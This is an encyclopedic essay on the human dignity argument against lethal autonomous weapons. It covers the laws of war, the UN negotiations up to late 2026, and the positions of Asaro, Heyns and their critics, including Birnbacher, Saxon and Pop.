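# Human dignity arguments against autonomous weapons: Asaro, Heyns and their critics

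## Autonomous weapons, the laws of war and the idea of dignity

The human dignity argument against autonomous weapons is a moral objection to letting machines decide whom to kill. An autonomous weapon is one that, once activated, selects and attacks targets without further human intervention. Many opponents worry that such a weapon might make mistakes. Defenders of the dignity argument go further and hold that a machine's decision to kill a person is wrong even when the laws of war allow the attack and the machine makes fewer mistakes than a soldier would. The philosopher Peter Asaro gave the argument an influential form in 2012, and Christof Heyns, then the UN's special rapporteur on extrajudicial executions, took it to the Human Rights Council in 2013. Critics doubt that the concept of dignity can support such a strong claim, and ask why anyone should respect a ban that might lead to more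 deaths.

### Who picks the target

A remotely piloted drone is not an autonomous weapon, because people choose each target. The crew of an American MQ-9 Reaper may sit thousands of kilometres from the aircraft, but they watch a video feed, choose a particular person or vehicle and fire the missile themselves. The crew of the Harpy, an Israeli weapon that dates from the 1990s, launches it towards an area where they expect enemy air defences. It circles there until its sensor picks up a signal that matches a known type of radar, then dives on the source and explodes. The crew chooses the area and the kind of target, but no one chooses the particular radar. Distance has little to do with this distinction, since the Reaper's crew may well be farther from their targets than the Harpy's crew. The dignity argument is about weapons that would select people the way the Harpy selects radars, for example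 by attacking anyone who matches the description "adult carrying a rifle".

In practice the line can be hard to draw. On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group agreed on a working definition, which covers any combination of weapons and technology that can identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life, without an operator intervening. Aurel Sari, in EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), points to networks in which one sensor spots a target, software elsewhere processes the data and a separate weapon fires. The parts involved can change with the circumstances, so it is not always possible to say beforehand which of them make up the weapon. In a session that the United Nations transcribed, the group's chair, the Dutch ambassador Robert in den Bosch, distinguished between a particular formation that the people planning an attack have identified themselves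 and a mere category of targets. If the planners supply only the category and the system determines which objects within it to attack, the system still meets the definition.

It is hard to establish how widely armies use such weapons, partly because an outsider who sees a strike can rarely tell whether a person approved it. In ABC News' *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026), an Associated Press report of 21 November, activists say that drones able to strike independently have been used in select instances but not widely. Campaigners have reason to stress the danger, so their admission that use is limited is fairly credible. Reuters' *States Agree to UN Talks Aiming to Regulate 'Killer Robots' by 2028* (2026) mentions alarm over use in Ukraine, Sudan and the Middle East. Armies in those wars also use semi-autonomous weapons, in which software assists with targeting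 and a person keeps some role in the attack, and news reports do not always distinguish the two kinds.

### The rules for killing in war

International humanitarian law, the usual name for the laws of war, limits whom fighters may attack and how. Under the rule of distinction, they may direct attacks at combatants and military objects, but never at civilians. Under proportionality, they must call off an attack if they expect it to cause civilian harm that would be excessive in relation to the military advantage they anticipate. Enemy combatants are lawful targets even while asleep or in retreat, unless they have surrendered, been captured or been put out of the fight by wounds. Defenders of the dignity argument therefore have to explain how killing combatants with an autonomous weapon can wrong them when a soldier may lawfully shoot them.

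Human rights law adds a right not to be arbitrarily deprived of life. A killing violates that right if it breaches the applicable law or lacks the justification the law requires. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice held that the right still applies in wartime, but that the laws of war then determine which killings are arbitrary. On that reading, a machine that complied with the rules of distinction and proportionality would not kill arbitrarily. Heyns nevertheless called such killings arbitrary, a claim that needs a fuller account of what makes a killing arbitrary.

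Where no specific rule applies, lawyers turn to the Martens clause, which the Russian delegate Friedrich Martens first proposed at the 1899 Hague peace conference. It keeps people under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Some lawyers treat these phrases as an independent test for new weapons. Others read the clause as a reminder that conduct is not permitted just because a treaty doesn't mention it.

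Campaigners base their main demand on a newer phrase, "meaningful human control". It means that a person exercises enough judgement and responsibility over the use of force to count as its author. States disagree about how much is enough, and many prefer the looser wording "context-appropriate human judgement and control".

### Objections that a better machine would answer

An objection to autonomous weapons is contingent if it would no longer apply once the weapons, or the laws governing them, became good enough. The clearest example is poor targeting. Software that cannot tell a farmer with a spade from a fighter with a rifle should not choose targets, but engineers may fix that. A second objection concerns accountability, because when the machine kills the wrong person, the programmer did not foresee it, the commander did not order it, and a court cannot punish the machine. A third is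 the fear that governments will start wars more readily if they risk fewer of their own soldiers.

Better targeting alone would not answer the last two objections, about accountability and the ease of starting wars. An accurate and cheap machine might, if anything, make wars easier to start. But a legislature could address both objections without changing the machine, by making the commander answer for every death as though he had fired the shot himself and by requiring a vote before each deployment.

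Suppose a drone correctly identifies and kills an enemy soldier at night, with no civilian nearby. It makes fewer mistakes than the infantry it replaced. The commander who launched it will answer for it in court, and parliament has approved the operation. The contingent objections do not apply to this death. Someone who still thinks the soldier has suffered a wrong, beyond the wrong of the war itself, has an objection in principle, one that would stand however well the weapon performed.

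Part of the accountability worry might survive in this form too. One could argue that a commander who accepts the blame for a choice he never made is still not its author. But this argument no longer depends on contingent facts, and it comes close to the dignity argument itself.

The distinction has practical consequences, because governments do defend these weapons on their performance. At a preparatory meeting in September 2026, Russia's delegate saw no convincing case for new restrictions and said the weapons had large advantages from the standpoint of humanitarian law, according to an automatic transcript in the United Nations' *Seventh Review Conference of the High Contracting Parties to the Convention*. Good evidence for that claim would answer opponents who rely on bad targeting, but not those who object in principle. Those who object in principle, however, cannot cite malfunctions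 and massacres as support, and have to explain what is wrong with killing that goes exactly to plan.

### What "dignity" can mean

Human dignity is the equal worth that every person has and that others must respect. People who agree on this still mean different things by "dignity".

The Universal Declaration of Human Rights of 1948 states that all human beings are "born free and equal in dignity and rights". Dignity in this sense is an inherent worth that people do not earn and cannot lose. A torturer fails to respect his victim's dignity but does not take it away, and a weapon could not destroy it either. The dignity objection to autonomous weapons would therefore have to be that people who use them fail to show the respect they owe to those the weapons kill.

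Immanuel Kant argued in 1785 that one must treat humanity, in oneself and in others, always as an end and never merely as a means. The word "merely" matters because everyone uses other people, as a passenger uses a bus driver. It is wrong to treat someone as only a thing to use, as if their own purposes did not count. A drone that matches a human shape against stored patterns has no attitude toward anyone, so a Kantian must look for the fault in the people who built it or sent it.

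Dignity can also mean social standing, which others can damage. Guards who strip prisoners or parade them before a crowd lower them in their own eyes and in the eyes of others. The Geneva Conventions of 1949 already forbid this as "outrages upon personal dignity", but the rule protects people who take no active part in the fighting, such as prisoners and the wounded, and not combatants who are still lawful targets. It is also unclear how a drone humiliates someone who dies instantly without seeing it. The humiliation argument seems easier to make for people who have to live with the drones overhead.

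Lawyers also distinguish between dignity as a right in itself and dignity as the basis of other rights. Germany's constitution makes dignity inviolable, and courts enforce it. In 2006 the Federal Constitutional Court struck down a statute that let the air force shoot down a hijacked airliner, because the state would have treated the innocent passengers as mere objects in order to save people on the ground. The preamble to the 1966 International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights instead describes human rights as deriving from the inherent dignity of the person. If dignity is a right in itself, opponents of autonomous weapons can appeal to it directly and may be able to resist weighing it against the number of lives saved, but if it is only the source of rights, they still have to name a right that the weapon violates. Dieter Birnbacher, Ariadna Pop and Amanda Sharkey, among others, disagree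 about which of these senses, if any, applies to a death by autonomous weapon.

### The campaign and the UN talks

Organised opposition began in 2009, when Asaro, the roboticist Noel Sharkey and two colleagues founded the International Committee for Robot Arms Control. In November 2012 Human Rights Watch and Harvard Law School's human rights clinic published *Losing Humanity*, which called for a ban before the weapons existed. Its case rested largely on contingent claims that machines would struggle to comply with humanitarian law and that nobody would be held responsible for the crimes that resulted. Campaign groups formed a coalition, now known as Stop Killer Robots, in 2013.

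Governments began discussing autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with separate protocols on particular arms, such as blinding lasers. Informal expert meetings ran from 2014 to 2016, and a formal Group of Governmental Experts took over in 2017. The convention has 128 member states and works by consensus, so a single government can block a decision.

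From 2024 the group worked on a "rolling text", a draft that in den Bosch revised after each round. The November 2024 version included a ban on using weapons that operate without context-appropriate human control and judgement, according to Digital Watch's *GGE on lethal autonomous weapons systems*. By December 2025 the drafters had settled for a sentence saying such control was "needed". In its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026), delivered in January, Human Rights Watch asked for an explicit ban on systems that lack such control. It also asked for a prohibition on autonomous weapons that target people, citing the loss of human dignity as one reason.

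The GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), as it stood on 18 December 2025, does not contain the word "dignity". It mentions ethics once, in a list of measures that states "should" take. The list includes a responsible chain of command, a human assessment of legal obligations and "due regard for ethical considerations", which the text does not specify. The prohibitions all concern compliance with humanitarian law and cover weapons that cause unnecessary suffering, are inherently indiscriminate, or have effects the user cannot anticipate and limit. A machine that complied with the law better than soldiers do would not fall under any of them. One recommendation, to restrict use to "military objects", would rule out targeting people if states read it literally, but the draft justifies it by the risk to civilians. The dignity argument finds its strongest support in the Martens clause, which the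 draft repeats and which covers combatants as well as civilians.

States altered the draft before they adopted it on 4 September 2026. According to the United Nations transcript of a meeting a week later, Austria's delegate complained that a few delegations had forced late changes and that important paragraphs had been removed, so the December draft does not prove that the phrase "ethical considerations" survived. At the same meeting, in den Bosch summarized the adopted text's treatment of the definition, humanitarian law, human control, risk reduction and accountability, without mentioning dignity or ethics. A summary could omit one phrase, so this is weak evidence that the phrase was cut. The summary is better evidence of the purpose of human control in the adopted text, which in den Bosch described as ensuring compliance with the law. The control required may also be limited, since Turkey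 joined the consensus on the understanding that the text on human control creates no new legal standard and does not require constant direct control.

The convention's review conference met in Geneva from 16 November 2026 and ended after four in the morning on Saturday the 21st. Seven countries, including Austria and Brazil, had proposed negotiations on a set of rules. Reuters reported that around 100 countries supported binding rules and that the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. Magnus Løvold, who writes for the campaigning group Lex International, describes how the wording changed on the last night in Løvold (2026), *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*. At about two o'clock, the text still had states "negotiate" an instrument "including prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by half past three "negotiate" had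 become "elaborate" and the phrase about prohibitions and restrictions was gone.

As of December 2026, the member states have committed to elaborate an instrument by consensus by 2028, but have not agreed on whether it will be legally binding. UN Secretary-General António Guterres had wanted states to conclude a legally binding agreement by 2026. The conference's Swiss chair, Julien Thoeni, called the deal a significant achievement, while some observers and former military officials want states to consider a forum where one government cannot block the rest. On 3 December, the International Committee of the Red Cross again called for a specific ban on autonomous weapons that target people, which the drafters had left out, in *Machines should not make life and death decisions* (2026).

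## Asaro and Heyns: why a human must decide to kill

The best-known arguments that only a human may decide to kill began as legal arguments, and the word "dignity" was added later. In *On banning autonomous weapon systems*, Asaro (2012) wanted a case for a ban that would hold however well the weapons worked. He separated the empirical question of whether a machine could make life-and-death decisions acceptably well from the moral question of whether it ought to make them at all. He warned that unless opponents can answer the moral question, they can only wait to see whether programmers settle the empirical one.

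The American air force divides an attack into six steps: find, fix, track, target, engage and assess. Asaro counts a system as an autonomous weapon if it carries out the "target" or "engage" step without direct human control, regardless of what software does in the other four. A treaty along these lines would be unusual because it would regulate how people decide to use a weapon, while earlier arms treaties dealt with particular weapons and their effects.

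### Asaro's argument from law

Asaro argues that the principle of distinction requires more than sorting people into civilians and combatants. His example is civilians who lose their protection because they take a direct part in hostilities. Guidance from the International Committee of the Red Cross sets three conditions for this. The act must be likely to harm a side's military operations or capacity, or to kill, injure or destroy people or things that the law protects. The harm must follow directly, in one causal step. The purpose of the act must be to help one party to the conflict at the expense of the other. A villager who shoots at soldiers while they are unlawfully attacking his family does not meet the last condition, so he keeps his protection, though on a video feed he may look just like an insurgent.

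Anyone applying this test has to understand the tactical situation, the likely causes and effects, and why the person is acting. Asaro concludes that the laws of war oblige combatants to consider the loss of life and property an attack may cause, rather than prescribing a calculation. In his reading, the laws also presuppose that combatants are human. This argument alone would not rule out autonomous weapons in principle, because a future machine might interpret the situation very well.

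Asaro therefore turns to due process, which he understands as a right to have human reason applied to one's case. A defendant can question a rule, or argue that it does not fit the circumstances, and someone has to consider the argument. If a state replaced its judges with software, it would take this right away, and Asaro says that no level of performance would make the replacement acceptable. The analogy with war is loose, since a sleeping enemy soldier has no right to a hearing. Only a narrower claim carries over, that some person must consider whether the rule really applies to this soldier before anyone kills him.

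Asaro next argues that nobody can give a machine the authority to kill, because a machine cannot bear responsibility. A private who fires a rifle acts on authority passed down from the commander-in-chief, and a responsible person holds it at every level. Officers may delegate it to a subordinate but must then oversee what the subordinate does. On his view, making the commander liable for every death would not make it possible to delegate this authority to a machine. A defender of the weapons could reply that the commander has only used a tool, without delegating anything. Asaro admits that mines and some guided missiles are precursors of autonomous weapons, and he would leave borderline cases such as missile defences to the treaty's negotiators.

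From these steps he infers that killing without a human decision is arbitrary. He writes that a decision to kill is legitimate only if it is not arbitrary, and that there is "no way to guarantee" this without human control, supervision and responsibility. The conclusion does not follow as worded, because the lack of a guarantee does not make a killing arbitrary, and human soldiers offer no guarantee either. The argument is stronger if human consideration is part of what makes a killing non-arbitrary, much as a fair trial is part of what makes a punishment just even when the defendant is guilty. Killing without that consideration would then be arbitrary however rarely the machine made mistakes.

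On this reading, Asaro can agree with the International Court of Justice that the laws of war determine which killings are arbitrary, because he thinks those laws already require a human decision. But he says the requirement is only implicit. The law professors Kenneth Anderson and Matthew Waxman had complained that the moral objection rests on a principle that people simply accept or reject. Asaro replies that anyone who accepts the laws of war has already accepted the principle, but this will convince only those who interpret those laws as he does.

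### The better machine as an adviser

Some roboticists expect machines to obey the law better than soldiers do. Ronald Arkin proposed an "ethical governor", software that would stop a weapon from doing anything the laws of war prohibit, and pointed out that a robot can be sacrificed where nobody would expect a soldier to give up his life. Asaro replies that remote control already takes soldiers out of danger, which removes much of the fear and stress behind their mistakes without automating the decision to fire. He adds that if a machine could outperform people at telling civilians from combatants, or at judging proportionality, it could advise a human. For example, the software might warn an operator that the figure on the roof is probably a child, and the operator would hold fire.

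The adviser reply works well against the claim that a ban would give up machines' better perception. It is weaker where armies want autonomy for other reasons, such as faster reactions or the ability to keep fighting after the enemy cuts the communication link. A human who overrules good advice may also make things worse. Asaro accepts this, since he thinks a person should review the machine's choice even when the machine is measurably better, but he does not say how many additional deaths would be too many.

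He also does not accept just any human in the loop. Commanders could put a poorly trained person in front of a screen that streams a list of targets and tell them to press a button for each. He thinks someone with too little time to think or too little information may be no better than an automaton. The person who decides must have time to deliberate, proper training and adequate information, and must be accountable for the result. These conditions make the adviser reply harder to defend, because giving operators time to disagree with the machine sacrifices some of its speed, and without that time they are only pressing a button.

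Asaro also made claims about what computers cannot do, and these are now dated. He wrote that human judgement exceeds any conceivable computational system, and that no known algorithm could draw insight from conflicting legal perspectives. He contrasted law with chess, where the rules leave nothing to interpret. Today's language models interpret legal texts and argue both sides of a case, although that hardly shows that a weapon could do so reliably in combat. Asaro's argument does not need these claims. If machines learned to interpret the law as well as any officer, his points about due process and delegation would remain, but they would have to support the conclusion on their own.

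### Heyns at the Human Rights Council

Much of Heyns's *Report of the Special Rapporteur on extrajudicial, summary or arbitrary executions* (2013) deals with contingent objections to autonomous weapons, but paragraphs 89 to 97 address the objection in principle. Heyns observes that most legal and moral codes assume that humans make the gravest decisions. The 1907 Hague Convention requires combatants to have a person in command of them, and legal systems are reluctant to try people in their absence. Courts do not let machines judge cases, although sports officials let them call the lines. He credits Asaro with the argument that killing without a human decision is arbitrary. He then asks whether letting machines decide whom to kill would be inherently wrong even if they obeyed the laws of war and saved lives on average. If so, he says, nothing else could justify deploying them.

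Heyns's own reason concerns the burden of killing more than legal authority. He thinks someone has to make the decision and carry each death as their own burden. "Machines lack morality and mortality", he writes, and so should not have power over life and death. As evidence that the burden matters, he cites the leaders who made the central military decisions of the world wars and then founded the United Nations to prevent another. This claim about long-term consequences is shaky, since fear of nuclear weapons explains the absence of a third world war at least as well.

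Heyns also cites the philosopher Robert Sparrow, who says that using such robots treats people like "vermin" to be exterminated. Heyns likens the weapons to a mechanised pesticide. He concedes that such language is emotive, but thinks the strength of people's intuitive reactions should count for something. The pesticide image is the closest the report comes to a dignity argument. A government that released such weapons would not need to think about each enemy, just as someone who puts down poison does not think about each rat.

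Heyns's recommendations are milder than these paragraphs suggest. He asked each state to declare a national moratorium on activities including testing, producing, acquiring and using the weapons until there was an international framework. He also wanted a panel of experts to report within a year. Asaro had called for a treaty ban, but Heyns left room for particular uses if the states that wanted them could make a strong enough case. That is hard to reconcile with an objection that nothing could outweigh. The most likely explanation is that in 2013 he was raising the principle as a question and had not yet committed to an answer. ICLA's page *Prof Christof Heyns placed the issue of autonomous weapon systems on the agenda of the UNHRC in May 2013* quotes him as saying that the real question was "how big a role" technology should have in targeting.

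### Where the word "dignity" came from

Asaro uses the word "dignity" once in his 2012 article, in the first sentence of the conclusion, in a list with morality, justice and law. Heyns does not use it at all in his 2013 report. Later writers still treat Asaro's article as a founding text. Amanda Sharkey (2018) lists it among the dignity arguments, and Rosert and Sauer (2019), in *Prohibiting Autonomous Weapons*, credit the dignity requirement to Asaro and Mark Gubrud. This is fair to the article's content, because Asaro demands that someone consider each person before killing them, though he does not explain what dignity is.

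Gubrud was more explicit in *The Principle of Humanity in Conflict*, a personal essay from 2012 on the website of ICRAC, the committee that Asaro had co-founded. He proposed a principle headed "Human Dignity", which included a human right "not to be killed on the decision of machines". His view of the law was nearly the opposite of Asaro's. He thought that nobody could derive the prohibition from existing law or just war theory, because the threat was new, and that campaigners should openly declare a new principle.

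Heyns took up the word "dignity" in 2014, when he addressed the first expert meeting on autonomous weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons. Reaching Critical Will's *Autonomous weapons firmly on international agenda* recorded his argument that attacks without human deliberation undermine human dignity. The text of the talk is in *Remotely Piloted Aircraft (Armed Drones) and Autonomous Weapons Systems*, a collection of documents from the UN mandate. In April 2015 he told the same forum that he had used the meetings of the past two years to draw attention to dignity. He developed the idea in a book chapter, *Autonomous weapons systems: living a dignified life and dying a dignified death* (2016), which describes how people, already physically absent from the battlefield, could become "psychologically absent" as well. The fullest version is his article *Autonomous weapons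 in armed conflict and the right to a dignified life* (2017).

### Heyns's dignity argument

Dignity has an uncertain place in human rights treaties. The 1966 covenant refers to it only in passing, and the European Convention on Human Rights does not list it as a right. Heyns relies on the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, which does list it, and on the African Commission's view that the right to life protects a "dignified life" and not just biological survival. This lets him explain how a machine could wrong a lawful target. An enemy combatant has lost legal protection against attack but keeps his other rights, including dignity.

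Heyns first argues that people who use autonomous weapons wrong their victims by treating them as objects. Dignity requires others to take each person seriously as a separate and irreplaceable individual. An autonomous weapon compares sensor readings with a description, and anyone who fits the description becomes something to destroy, reduced in his words to "the 0's and 1's of the digital code". He thinks this is even clearer for bystanders who die as incidental casualties. Artillery crews also reduce people to coordinates, so the complaint must be that nobody at any point considers the victim as anything more than data.

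Heyns next considers mercy. Someone facing a human enemy can appeal to that enemy's humanity, or at least hope that it will make a difference. In December 1943 the German pilot Franz Stigler came upon a damaged Allied B-17 bomber, a lawful target. Shooting it down would have qualified him for a Knight's Cross, but he escorted it to safety so that other Germans would not fire on it. Heyns argues that killing in war has required both legal permission and a human being's judgment that it is warranted. An autonomous weapon removes that judgment, and if its makers set it to use all the force the law allows, it will kill people whom a soldier might have spared.

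The Stigler case supports two different claims. The first is that human restraint saves lives, which depends on the circumstances. Engineers could program a weapon to spare crippled aircraft, and, as Heyns acknowledges, human soldiers also commit massacres out of fear or revenge. The second is that people should not have to live without any possibility of mercy, however many of them a machine would spare. In the 2014 talk, Heyns compared this with life imprisonment without parole, which many legal systems regard as cruel because it leaves the prisoner no hope. He concedes that in modern warfare most targets have no real chance to plead with anyone. Dieter Birnbacher doubts that it makes much difference to victims whether a human or a machine kills them.

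Another objection is that people make the decision to kill too early. Whoever writes the software or activates the weapon decides without knowing the circumstances in which it will fire. Heyns compares this with a mandatory death penalty, under which a legislature decides in advance that everyone who meets certain criteria must die. Human rights bodies object to such laws because a judge should consider whether each defendant's case calls for death. Heyns reads the German ruling on hijacked airliners in a similar way, arguing that the statute was wrong partly because legislators had approved killing a category of people in a hypothetical case, before any emergency forced them to choose.

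Neither comparison fits war very well, because the state does not face an enemy fighter in either case. The airline passengers were innocent, and the condemned prisoner is already in custody. Heyns himself notes that the laws of war let commanders attack people by category, without showing that each one poses an immediate threat. An infantry officer who orders an attack on an enemy platoon has not examined each soldier's case either. Unlike the programmer, though, the officer knows the situation at the time. The complaint is therefore strongest against weapons that operate for long periods after activation, and weak against those that strike within seconds.

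Heyns also thinks the manner of death matters. People distinguish a good death from a bad one, and he borrows the physician Atul Gawande's idea that a life is like a story, in which the ending affects the meaning of the whole. International law prohibits some methods of execution, such as stoning, even where it permits the death penalty. Heyns sees a difficulty with this analogy, since a missile kills in the same way whether a human or a machine chose the target. He has to say that the choice itself is part of how a person dies. He adds that knowing a machine might decide to kill them affects people's dignity beforehand, and this would apply to many people whom no machine ever attacks.

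The last part of Heyns's argument is about the dignity of the side that uses the weapons. He takes dignity to include being a moral agent, someone who makes moral choices and answers for the results. Citizens whose army leaves the killing to machines lose some of that agency, he argues, because the machines kill in their name and none of them has made the choice. This part of the argument doesn't have to explain what a dead soldier suffers. But it implies that the attackers are also wronged, which may seem odd to someone who objects mainly on behalf of the person targeted.

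### Every use of force, or somewhere in the loop

Heyns had moved closer to Asaro by 2017. In 2014 he had seen no quick answer when saving lives conflicted with protecting dignity. He now held that states should prohibit fully autonomous weapons, by which he meant only autonomous weapons that lack meaningful human control, even if they would save lives. He and Asaro still disagreed about how close the human decision must be to the killing.

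Asaro wants an informed and considered human decision "in each and every use of force". Heyns asks for deliberation "somewhere in the decision-making loop", though not necessarily before each release of force. He was stricter in the 2014 talk, which dealt largely with policing. He doubted there that autonomous weapons could be lawful without some human control over every release of force. But he still allowed a computer to fire, as in his example of snipers who surround a group of hostage-takers. Each sniper picks a target, and a central computer fires all the rifles when every sniper has a clear shot.

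Heyns gives a wartime example in which an enemy commander is in a building with civilians. Bombing the building might be lawful if the commander is important enough. A weapon that could enter, find the commander and kill no one else would avoid those civilian deaths. Heyns thinks people could keep meaningful control over such a weapon because they choose the individual, confine the weapon to one building and have it strike soon after launch. He suggests that armies may even have a duty to use accurate weapons that remain under such control. Asaro would probably object because, after launch, the weapon would find the commander and decide when to fire, with no human reviewing that decision.

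Asaro and Heyns differ more over the most permissive case that Heyns considers. He can imagine meaningful human control where people only write the original program and can override the machine, provided that events move slowly enough for them to use the override. Under Asaro's definition, this would be an autonomous weapon, because the machine engages the target unless someone intervenes. Accepting it is also hard to reconcile with Heyns's own objection to killing that people decide on in advance and in the abstract. The programmer has decided in that way, so the supervisor would have to supply the missing deliberation. One can plausibly say that a human decided if the supervisor watches closely and chooses not to intervene, but a supervisor watching twenty machines may look away from one of them, and it may then kill a person nobody has thought about.

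## Birnbacher, Pop and Sharkey: what dignity means and whose is violated

Asaro and Heyns would both object if a machine killed a person whom nobody had thought about. The German philosopher Dieter Birnbacher doubts that such a death would, for that reason alone, offend the victim's dignity. In *Are autonomous weapons systems a threat to human dignity?* (2016), he observes that since 1948 the word "dignity" has let even fierce adversaries agree on a text, because each side can interpret it differently. Its content has also grown, usually in response to new threats, including new technologies. But it has grown through additions to the list of basic rights, and Birnbacher ties appeals to dignity to those rights. Zając (2020), in *No Right To Mercy*, takes this to mean that nobody can sensibly say "my dignity was violated, but none of my rights were".

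### Five minimum rights

Birnbacher objects to three common uses of the word "dignity", which he calls inflationary. Some writers apply it to humanity as a whole, though in his view only individual people have dignity. Others call any immoral act a violation of dignity, which makes the word redundant. Still others use it to express revulsion or to end an argument. Heyns's comparison of autonomous weapons to a pesticide comes close to this last use.

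The computer scientist Amanda Sharkey, who supports a ban, sets out Birnbacher's own account in *Autonomous weapons systems, killer robots and human dignity*, an article that appeared online in 2018 and in print in 2019. For Birnbacher, dignity implies a tentative list of five rights:

- not to suffer severe humiliation or become an object of public contempt
- to have a minimum of freedom of action and decision
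- to receive support in situations of severe need
- to have a minimum quality of life and relief from suffering
- not to serve merely as a means to other people's ends, without consent and with severe harm or a risk of it

Birnbacher would also count privacy among the rights that make up dignity. Only a minimum of each right belongs to dignity. A curfew, for example, restricts people's freedom, but someone who has to be home by ten still has the minimum of freedom that dignity requires.

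Nothing on the list concerns who or what decides to kill, so on Birnbacher's account a machine's decision offends dignity only if it leads to one of the listed wrongs. An opponent of the weapons could reply that the list is unfinished and that, if new technology can extend the concept of dignity, the list should include Mark Gubrud's proposed right not to be killed on the decision of machines. Birnbacher leaves room for this, but he expects additions to be continuous with what dignity already covers. The opponent would have to show, for instance, that a machine's decision treats its victim merely as a means in a way that a soldier's does not.

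### Soldiers and civilians

Birnbacher quickly sets soldiers aside, writing that they are "part of the game" since they know what war involves and may be able to opt out.

This is the weakest step in his case. Conscripts often cannot opt out, and they have not consented to the risk, which matters for the fifth right. Zając thinks autonomous weapons are permissible but still rejects the step. An army may kill enemy soldiers, but it may not do so treacherously or cause them needless suffering, so it can wrong a soldier it is entitled to kill. The two sides dispute whether autonomous weapons wrong soldiers in some further way. Perišić (2025), in *Killed by Robot or Human*, adds that if dignity is the intrinsic worth of every human being, soldiers have it too, and that they are the weaker party when they face machines.

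Civilians usually cannot get out of the way, so Birnbacher takes their claim more seriously. He still rejects Heyns's view that giving machines power over life and death is demeaning in itself. In Sharkey's account of the chapter, Birnbacher finds that the weapons humiliate civilians only through the mental suffering they cause. Usually only one side has the weapons, people on the ground cannot predict or understand what they will do, and they are poor at telling civilians from combatants. The resulting dread could be intense enough to deprive people of even a minimum quality of life, which would violate the fourth right. Birnbacher also thinks that an army that uses the weapons against civilians violates the fifth right, because it uses the civilians for ends that are not their own.

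Missiles and remotely piloted drones can cause the same dread. Much of it would also go away if the machines improved. Villagers who had learned over several years that the drones overhead hit only armed fighters might fear them less than they would fear a nervous gunner. Birnbacher's objection therefore depends on how much fear the weapons cause. It may justify strict limits on how armies use them near civilians, but it gives no reason to forbid a machine that frightens civilians less than the alternative.

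### One person, a group or the species

Sharkey credits an anonymous reviewer with a reply to Birnbacher's complaint about the dignity of the species. People who say that delegating the decision to kill offends human dignity may mean that each act of delegation wrongs the particular person the machine then kills, rather than humanity as a whole. This answers the complaint, but it does not explain what the wrong is. To explain it, they would have to identify a right on Birnbacher's list that the delegation violates or, if they reject the list, say what else dignity includes.

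Some writers think that groups can have dignity. Sharkey cites the philosopher Micha Werner, who found three uses of the phrase "collective dignity". It can refer to the duties of a body such as a government, or to an identifiable group, which loses dignity when someone humiliates one of its members. Opponents of human cloning use it for the whole species. Werner accepts in principle that a collective can have dignity but does not find the idea useful, because the rights and duties that come with belonging to a group may be individual ones.

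The dignity of a group is a more promising basis for objecting to autonomous weapons than the dignity of the species. Suppose an army set its machines to attack any man of fighting age in a certain valley. The survivors could complain that the army had made all of them targets because of what they were, but they could make the same complaint if the army had given that order to human snipers.

### The people who hand over the decision

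Dan Saxon, who was a prosecutor at the UN tribunal for the former Yugoslavia, argues in *Autonomous Weapon Systems, Human Dignity and International Law* (2016) that an otherwise lawful killing by an autonomous weapon violates the dignity of the living, who have handed over their judgement to a machine. Opponents of the weapons have focused on the dead, whose dignity he thinks such a killing does not violate.

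The first half of Saxon's argument responds to a 2014 talk in which Asaro said that people deserve a valid reason for the loss of their lives. Saxon replies that the laws of war have never required soldiers to give their enemies a reason. Civilians killed in a proportionate attack are unlikely to know the reasoning behind it either. He also thinks Asaro partly confuses the loss of life with the loss of dignity, which often has more to do with how people live. In 2001 the Yugoslavia tribunal held that murder is not in itself an outrage upon personal dignity. The International Criminal Court does count the mistreatment of corpses, such as burying them in latrine pits, as such an outrage. But Saxon notes that the case law concerns what was done to the victims, not who or what did it.

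Saxon concludes more from the case law than it supports. "Outrages upon personal dignity" is a specific crime, and a killing could offend dignity in a moral sense without being that crime. Saxon himself notes that the German ruling on hijacked airliners counts against his conclusion, because the court called human life the vital basis of dignity. Asaro could also reply that someone needs to have had a reason for killing this person, even if the victim never hears it.

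The second half of the argument is about the people who stop making such decisions, whom Saxon (2021), in *Fighting Machines*, identifies as soldiers, commanders and police officers. He thinks they develop judgement by facing hard choices and reflecting on them afterwards, and that they lose part of their dignity if they leave the gravest choices to machines. The speed of the weapons makes this worse, because nobody will be able to follow a machine's bad reasoning as it develops and step in. People can study the records later, but by then they have lost the chance to think it through. Some object that pilots already leave much of their flying to an autopilot. Saxon answers that an autopilot follows mechanical rules about things like altitude, while a decision to kill involves conflicting values. He accepts that the weapons could spare soldiers traumatic memories and that keeping the decision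 with humans may lead to more deaths, but he still thinks the long-term harm of delegation is too great, except in extraordinary circumstances. He calls for weapons designed so that humans and machines work as a team.

Heyns had made a similar point about the side that uses the weapons, but Saxon makes it the centre of his case, so he doesn't have to say what a dead soldier has lost. The person with a complaint is then the commander, who may not want to make it. An officer who would rather not choose who dies could give up the right to choose, unless the law protects people's dignity against their own wishes. Saxon accepts this and is willing to defend limits based on "principled paternalism". Another difficulty is that the argument isn't really about killing by machine. A general who let software plan a whole campaign, while soldiers did all the shooting, might give up more judgement than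 one who let a machine fire at a single target.

### Pop's dilemma

In a 2018 post for the blog of the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), Ariadna Pop, a Swiss diplomat with a doctorate in philosophy, asked what opponents of autonomous weapons could mean by dignity. She considered two philosophical accounts of dignity and thought neither supported the opponents' conclusion.

In the first account, which comes from Kant, people have unconditional worth because they are autonomous. Pop takes autonomy, for the sake of argument, to be the ability to make one's own choices. An autonomous weapon that kills people against their will takes that ability away, but so does a missile or a rifle. If an attack offends dignity because it overrides the victim's agency, every weapon offends dignity, and this account gives no reason to single out autonomous ones.

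The second account comes from the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron. Dignity once meant the high rank of a noble, and Waldron argues that the modern idea raises everyone to something like that rank, with the respect that goes with it. If machines rank below people, a machine that kills a person fails to show the deference that person is due. This version would at least distinguish autonomous weapons from those a soldier fires. But Pop points out that campaigners usually appeal to intrinsic worth instead. She also doubts the account itself, because it seems to imply that animals, bacteria and viruses violate the dignity of the people they kill. Its defenders would also have to explain why an artificial intelligence must rank below a human being, without simply preferring their own species. She advises people to stop using the concept of dignity in this debate until they agree on what it means.

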